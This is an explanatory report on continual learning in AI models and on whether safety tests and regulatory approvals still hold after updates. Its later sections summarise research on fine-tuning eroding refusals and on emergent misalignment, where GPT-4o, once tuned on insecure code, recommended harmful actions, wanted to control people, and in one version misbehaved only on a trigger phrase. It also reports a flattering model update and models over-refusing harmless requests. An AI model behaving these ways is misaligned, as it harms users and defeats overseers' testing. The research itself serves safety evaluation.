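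In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel writes that developers train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, hoping to produce a general problem-solver. He thinks the developer also has to be able to repeat the task thousands of times. This is easy in programming, where a thousand copies of a model can each work on an identical copy of the same software. But Amazon would block a thousand copies that tried to practise buying things on its real website. He suggests that this is one reason models have been slower to learn to operate a computer than to write code.

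Patel expects developers to solve that problem by building imitation websites. He sees no such solution for running a business, arguing a court case or winning an election, where feedback may take years and nobody can rerun the events. For these tasks, a system would have to learn from a small amount of real experience, as people do.

He also argues that the context window is the wrong place to keep that experience. While it reads, Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, stores about 320 kilobytes of numbers for each token. Its training text was so long that its weights hold only 0.075 bits per token, about 35 million times less. At 30,000 tokens a day, 500 days of work would take up

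$$500 \times 30{,}000 \times 320 \text{ kilobytes} \approx 4.8 \text{ terabytes}$$

for a single assistant, or about 34 times the size of the model itself. Weights are compact because training keeps general patterns and drops most of the detail. But ordinary training needs far more experience than one workplace provides. That leaves a system that learns quickly in a form too bulky to keep, or compactly but too slowly.

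Patel sees two possible ways for a deployed model to learn from its work. One is self-distillation, which would move what the model learned in its context window into its weights. The other, which he calls dreaming and considers more speculative, is for the model to build a simulation of its workplace and practise there. He imagines that by the end of 2027 a system might work alongside someone for a week and then, if that person approved of the result, train on what it had learned.

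On Patel's podcast, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him that continual learning is a major obstacle. Sutskever described the goal as a system that can learn any job, like a bright teenager, rather than one that already knows every job at release.

Others think systems can go a long way without continual learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz told readers that language models at roughly their current level could transform society without it, Transformer reports. That may be true even if Patel is right, because a technology can have enormous effects without doing everything a person can. *When Memories Get Good* more directly disputes that the lack of continual learning is an obstacle. It predicts that ordinary notes will become "quite useful" over 2026 and 2027, because newer models are better at finding what matters in a long context and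 ignoring irrelevant notes.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are perhaps the best reply to Patel. They suggest that training on many tasks can produce a model that learns new ones from few attempts, with no change to its weights. Patel's storage figures also come from an older model, and he agrees that engineers have several working ways to shrink what a model stores. But the games don't test his harder examples, such as business decisions, because a player finds out within minutes whether a move worked, while a company may wait years to learn whether a decision was right.

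### Experience from every job

Patel also predicts that a widely deployed system would learn from all its users at once. He notes that serving customers uses 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing, and that almost none of this work improves the model. A system that could learn from this work would combine experience from more jobs than any person could hold.

He doesn't expect the first company with such a system to leave the others behind. In December 2025, he expected progress to be gradual, as it was with in-context learning. A laboratory would release an early version, its rivals would copy and improve it, and human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He also expected each further deployment to add less, because later copies would mostly repeat the experience of earlier ones.

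Pooling experience would continue to help with rare cases long after it had stopped helping with common ones. Suppose each accounts department has a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting a particular kind of tax dispute this year. A thousand departments then have a 63% chance of seeing at least one between them, and a second thousand raises that chance by only 23 percentage points. If the chance for each department is one in a million, the first thousand have about a 0.1% chance of seeing one, and the second thousand add almost as much.

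The system still has to learn from the one department that encountered the dispute. Cursor's pooled training works because users give the same kind of feedback hundreds of millions of times a day. Patel points out that no widely used product yet updates its weights differently for different users. A pooled update is also unlikely to include what is particular to one workplace, such as whom to ask when a supplier complains.

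### Can a frozen model imitate learning?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that any amount of context can replace changes to the weights. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he imagines a transformer that watches an AI system learn the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million steps. The transformer learns to predict the system's moves, and then its developer freezes its weights. Byrnes asks whether the frozen transformer would keep improving over the next ten million moves and discover strategies it never saw, as the original system might.

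He thinks it wouldn't. The original system changes its weights repeatedly, each change building on earlier ones. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of changes using only the temporary numbers it computes while reading. Those numbers pass through a fixed series of layers before each token, so a model with 80 layers can take at most 80 sequential steps before it has to output a token.

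In another example, Byrnes imagines that a developer removes all linear algebra from a model's training data and then puts textbooks on the subject in its context window. He predicts that the model couldn't solve difficult problems that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which in turn requires understanding matrices. A student spends weeks on these ideas and changes as she learns, while the model's weights stay the same for every token it writes.

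One reader replied that a model can get around the limit by working out what a matrix is, writing the explanation in its context window, and starting from there in the next pass. Byrnes answered that the explanation would be one more page of the textbook, and that a model unable to follow the book couldn't follow its own notes either. The reader countered that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself and to notice which ones fail.

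The disagreement is about whether any text can make an unfamiliar idea usable in a single pass through the network. The linear algebra experiment could help settle it, but Byrnes says nobody has run it. Astra clearly built on its own notes in ARC-AGI-3, but those games assume only basic knowledge and don't require learning many new concepts that build on one another. OpenAI says Sol has solved long-standing problems in mathematics, such as the cycle double cover conjecture. Byrnes could accept that too, because his claim is about inventing and using new concepts, and a proof can combine old ones.

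Some researchers claim to have trained transformers that learned how to learn by watching other systems. Byrnes objects that a model may only have learned the strategies it watched. He proposes showing it the early part of another system's training, stopping before that system plays well, and checking whether the model goes on to play better than anything it saw. A reader offered one paper as an example of a model improving in this way, but later agreed he had misread its graph. Another reader reported that a small network had learned to imitate an algorithm for choosing between slot machines and kept learning for 100 steps after training on only 50, which hints that the idea can work for very simple kinds of learning.

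Even if Byrnes is right, his argument applies only to models whose weights stay frozen. It doesn't cover Dong and colleagues' method, which puts lessons from the context window into the weights. Byrnes accepts that such a system would be learning continually, but he attributes the learning to the training software, not to the model's skill at imitation. He doubts that language models working alone could invent useful concepts and train themselves on them, though he told a reader who challenged this that time would tell.

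### Do existing methods only need scaling up?

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that a solution to continual learning may be close. An overhang here is a gap between what known methods could do and what current systems do with them. The essay compares language models to people with amnesia who remember their distant past and can follow a conversation but form no new memories. It suggests that Google's Titans and Hope designs, whose weights change as they process text, could connect a model's context to its long-term knowledge.

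In one experiment the essay describes, models had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from text in the context window. An ordinary model largely lost its ability to translate the first language after learning the second. A version with three sets of weights that changed at different speeds did almost as well as when it learned each language separately. With fine-tuning, Hope also answered questions about texts of 10 million tokens with over 90% accuracy.

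These models were small. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest Hope model 1.3 billion, although the researchers also added part of the design to a Llama model with 8 billion. Serving such models to many customers would also be expensive. A data centre saves money by processing many customers' requests together on one shared set of weights, and it loses much of that saving if each customer's weights change separately. According to the essay, the first uses will probably be updates that many customers share, or custom models for companies willing to pay.

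One reader of the essay thought that models lacked the right training data for continual learning. Models learn to handle long texts from books and documents, which rarely show someone failing at a task, getting feedback and improving. On this view, Titans might already be able to learn continually, but nobody has trained it on examples of this. If so, the problem would be partly easier, since large developers could pay for such data, but scaling the existing designs on ordinary text might not be enough.

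Bing Liu told Transformer that Nested Learning, the research behind Hope, was not a breakthrough and probably just made models "forget a little bit less". The Nested Learning tests measured how well the model kept memories, not whether it could learn new skills in real work. Ali Behrouz, who led the research, also doubted that it was enough. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that the field was three to five major papers away from a solution.

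Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed agree that forgetting can be solved, but they don't think larger language models will provide the rest of what's needed. According to Sequoia Capital, Sutton thinks these models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is far more complex than any system or simulator, so every system relies on approximations that it has to keep correcting. For the same reason, they call synthetic data "a big mistake", which conflicts with Patel's idea of dreaming. They want to build a system with a trillion weights that keeps learning while using only 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain.

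Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which resets little-used units in a network. The published experiments don't establish that, because they measured plasticity, and a network can keep its ability to learn while forgetting everything it learned before. The big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is too complex for a system to learn everything it needs in advance, is more convincing. But it doesn't show that every correction has to go into the network's weights, since a note is enough to record a change in one supplier's prices.

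### What happened to the predictions for 2026?

Two people at Anthropic expected faster progress than Patel did. In August 2025 Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". He later suggested that in-context learning may be enough, which would explain part of his confidence. Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher, predicted continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

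A long context supports Amodei's argument only if models can use it well. He has said that models may do worse on long texts because developers train them on shorter ones. Patel takes this as a hint that skills learned on short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. If short training texts are the cause, training on longer ones could fix the problem but would cost more.

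As of December 2026, public evidence did not show that Douglas's prediction had come true for learning that changes a model's weights. None of the largest developers was publicly known to improve its general-purpose models except by releasing new versions. Google's "sleep" method was still research, and Cursor's frequent updates applied only to programming models.

Douglas was closer to right under a looser definition that counts notes and context as learning. Astra worked out unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people need, and assistants with saved notes improved at some jobs. But even the best system in the *Continual Learning Exam* finished fewer than a quarter of its five-part jobs, and few employers would call that satisfying. Douglas may also have had unreleased systems in mind, whose performance outsiders can't check.

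## Do earlier tests and approvals still hold after an update?

A test result describes the system as it was when tested. Suppose the vendor of the accounts assistant tests it in January on a thousand invoices and several hundred harmful requests, such as a request for help disguising a bribe. The accounts department approves the assistant, which then changes every week. The table shows which January results still hold after each change, based on how each part of the system works.

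| Week | Change | January results that still hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant saves a note about courier invoices | Those for the model without notes, and for tasks that don't bring up the note | Tasks that might bring up the note |
| 2 | The department attaches an adapter | Only those for the assistant with the adapter removed | Everything, including the harmful requests |
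| 3 | The vendor replaces the model | None | Everything, including how the new model uses the old notes |
| 4 | The department returns to the January version | All, if the weights, notes and harness are identical | Whether the copies match |

An attached adapter affects every output, so one trained only on courier invoices could change how the assistant responds to the request about the bribe.

A system may need new tests even when nobody has changed it. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the European think tank CERRE, describes an imaginary hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The supplier of the first system recalibrates it on newer patients, which makes it more accurate. But "high risk" now describes a slightly different group of patients, so the alarm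 system may work less well.

### Losing safety training

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and later training can weaken these refusals through the same forgetting that affects other skills. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TRACE*, trained five chat models on eight tasks in a row, including code completion and German text simplification. After ordinary training of all its weights, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights fell from 43% to 2% on school mathematics. (The 43% comes from the paper's results table, while its abstract gives 28.8%.)

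Hou and colleagues cite TRACE as evidence that such training also erodes safety, but TRACE's own safety test didn't find that. In that test, Wang and colleagues gave two Llama models 178 prompts about hate speech before and after training, then had GPT-4 compare each model's answers from before and after. GPT-4 rated most pairs as ties.

A later experiment with three of the same tasks found a large loss of safety. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained adapters for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on harmless material (code, German summaries and science questions) in all six possible orders. Out of 240 harmful requests, the share that Mistral complied with rose from 52.1% to an average of 68.7%, and Llama's rose from 5.8% to 33.5%. TRACE may have missed a similar change because it tested only one kind of harm, but the two studies also used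 different models and training.

Llama's safety depended heavily on the order of training. It complied with 10.4% of harmful requests right after training on science questions when that stage came first, but with an average of 47.7% when it came last. A vendor therefore can't test an update once on the original model and assume it will be equally safe when applied after other updates.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also compared two ways of preserving a model's refusals, both using the same 500 stored examples. These examples paired harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. Replay trained the model on the stored answers, while distillation trained it on the original model's scores for each possible next token. The table shows averages over three task orders. The harmless requests in this test looked suspicious.

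| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Ordinary | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| With replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| With distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| With both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

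Replay nearly eliminated Mistral's harmful answers but made it refuse two-thirds of the harmless requests. Distillation kept both models' behavior close to the original, which is useful only if the original model behaved well. The models scored about the same on the three new tasks whichever method the researchers used, so a vendor that tested only the new skill would have noticed neither problem.

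Inspecting the model's internals could not replace testing its behaviour. In Mistral's internal numbers, distillation almost perfectly preserved a direction associated with refusing, while replay changed it considerably. Yet the model trained with replay gave far fewer harmful answers than the one trained with distillation.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, had already found that this kind of distillation worked best of several continual-learning methods. Their tests covered three tasks and three model families, and included training data to which they had added harmful examples.

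A single retest can also mislead. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on general questions and answers, with safety-related questions removed. They repeated each run with five random seeds, numbers that determine the chance details of training. Harmful compliance rose in every case, but the amount depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, one seed produced a model that complied with 73% of unsafe requests, while another produced one that complied with 82%, using the same data and settings. Training a model on its own answers did much less damage, which fits the earlier evidence about on-policy training.

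### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow subject can also make it behave badly on unrelated ones, even when nobody asks it to. Jan Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant gave programmers insecure code without warning them. When they asked it unrelated questions afterward, the model sometimes recommended harmful actions or wrote that it wanted to control people.

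After training on insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class, so the code alone doesn't explain it. In another version of the experiment, the model misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular phrase, so a safety test without that phrase would have missed the problem.

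Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, to rule out damage that any fine-tuning might cause. GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the open models did so in both of their training runs. Those two had more than 200 billion weights. This is a reason for concern about the largest deployed models, although 12 models is a small sample.

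Other researchers have produced the effect in much smaller models and with other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that 26.8% of answers to unrelated prompts were misaligned after narrow training on medicine, 34.5% after finance and 27.3% after sports. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reproduced the effect, but found that it depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data, and argues that earlier work may have overstated its robustness. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how easily the effect occurs. For the accounts assistant, the closest risk might be training on old records in which staff had disguised private spending as business costs, though none of these experiments used such data.

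Stopping training earlier often helps prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the open models that became misaligned had learned, on average, 93% of the new task by the last checkpoint before the misalignment appeared. That checkpoint ranged from step 8 to step 36 of 40, so a developer has to test intermediate versions instead of choosing one stopping point for every model.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compared five other defences. A penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs prevented most misalignment, but it also hindered an arithmetic task that required very different behaviour. No method worked perfectly, but mixing ordinary questions and answers into the training data worked best overall, provided the researchers chose answers to which deliberately misaligned models assigned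 much lower probability than the original model did.

A defence can also make the remaining problem harder to find. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three defences reduced misalignment but left some that appeared only in response to certain prompts, including harmless ones. Misalignment can also occur without any change to the weights. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which bad examples in the context window alone produced misaligned answers at rates of 2% to 17% for medical and security subjects.

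### What the rules require

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk uses, which include screening job applicants but not coding invoices. The provider of a high-risk system must first check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the same customer keeps using the system (myctrl.tools, *Article 43.4*).

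Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A system that keeps learning can therefore change without a new assessment if the provider specified, assessed and documented those changes beforehand. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives the same exception for systems that adapt automatically. An amending law postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

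CERRE, whose project had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, points out that the line between routine and substantial changes is unclear in ordinary cases. An employer might retrain a hiring system each year on the latest applications, which could change its accuracy for different groups. Or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model. Either change could be routine or substantial, depending on what the first assessment covered, so providers have a reason to describe their planned changes broadly.

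EU product guidance also lets a provider skip tests on aspects of a product that a modification didn't affect. That makes sense for a machine with a new safety guard, but the provider of a neural network may not know what an update affected until it has run the tests. For example, training a model on science questions can change how it responds to a request for help with a crime.

For general-purpose models, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use computing to decide when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The threshold is one-third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is one-third of 10²⁵ operations for a model in the Act's "systemic risk" class and one-third of 10²³ for other models. A common estimate of training computing is

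$$C \approx 6 \times \text{weights} \times \text{tokens}$$

Training an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so its threshold is a third of that, 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens of invoices takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, 500,000 times less than the threshold. The threshold determines who has a provider's legal duties, but it is a poor guide to whether earlier safety results still hold. Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on only about 6,000 examples.

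The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles planned updates to medical devices through predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in 2022. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each.

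In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software in an intensive care unit raises an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as it detects real emergencies at least as well as before. If the new version can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer can't market it for that purpose under the plan, because the FDA has not reviewed that use.

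AI laboratories decide for themselves when to reassess general-purpose models. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, relies on risk reports every three to six months, with further discussion when the company releases a significantly more capable model. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models, updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and changes in how OpenAI deploys a model that make earlier reports inapplicable.

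Triggers based on capability can miss a model that becomes more prone to causing harm without becoming more capable. They also depend on the developer to notice and judge the change. Annual audits, such as those in Illinois's SB 315, have a fixed date, so their timing doesn't depend on the developer's judgment. But a system updated weekly goes through 52 versions in a year, and most of them will be out of use by the time of the audit, though the auditor can still check whether the developer followed its testing procedure.

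### Checking a system that changes every week

Retesting every version gives the most direct evidence, and automated tests can be quick enough that Cursor fits them into a cycle of about five hours. But detecting rare faults takes large tests. If a version gives no harmful answers to n independent test requests, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true rate of harmful answers is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 requests without a failure. The result applies only to the kinds of request in the test.

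Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each weekly test has a 5% chance of rejecting a harmless update, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. The vendor has to investigate each false alarm while customers wait, and may be tempted to ignore the next warning.

In a staged release, the vendor gives the update to a few users first and keeps the old version ready. Suppose its customers process 10,000 invoices a day and a new fault affects one in a thousand. If the vendor sends 5% of the invoices to the new version, it has a 39% chance of encountering the fault on the first day and a 97% chance within a week. About 3.5 invoices would go wrong in that week, compared with 70 after a full release. This works only if someone notices the errors during the staged release, so a fault that an auditor finds a year later would pass through every stage.

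OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows both the value and the limits of this approach. The update did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company began restoring the old version within days. Rolling back the accounts assistant would mean removing any bad notes as well as restoring the weights, and it would not recover a payment already sent to the wrong supplier.

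Human approval works best for notes, because a clerk can read "courier invoices go under marketing" and reject it in seconds. Nobody can review millions of changed weights by reading them, so a person who approves an adapter is relying on its test results. Approving notes also becomes a formality if the assistant produces hundreds a day.

Limiting what may change can reduce the number of tests and approvals needed. The department could let the assistant add notes about ledger codes but not about payment limits, and use separate software that the model can't alter to block payments to new bank accounts. Such limits hold even if an update changes the model in a way no test detected, but they also prevent the assistant from learning some things that would make it more useful.

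Delaying an update is also risky, because the old version keeps making mistakes that the update would fix. Waiting a month for a slightly better adapter does the accounts department little harm, since a clerk can approve a note about courier invoices the same day. Monthly updates would also need 12 full tests a year instead of 52, leaving more time for each. But someone could exploit a security flaw during that month, so it is safer to switch off the affected feature at once and test the repair before turning it back on.
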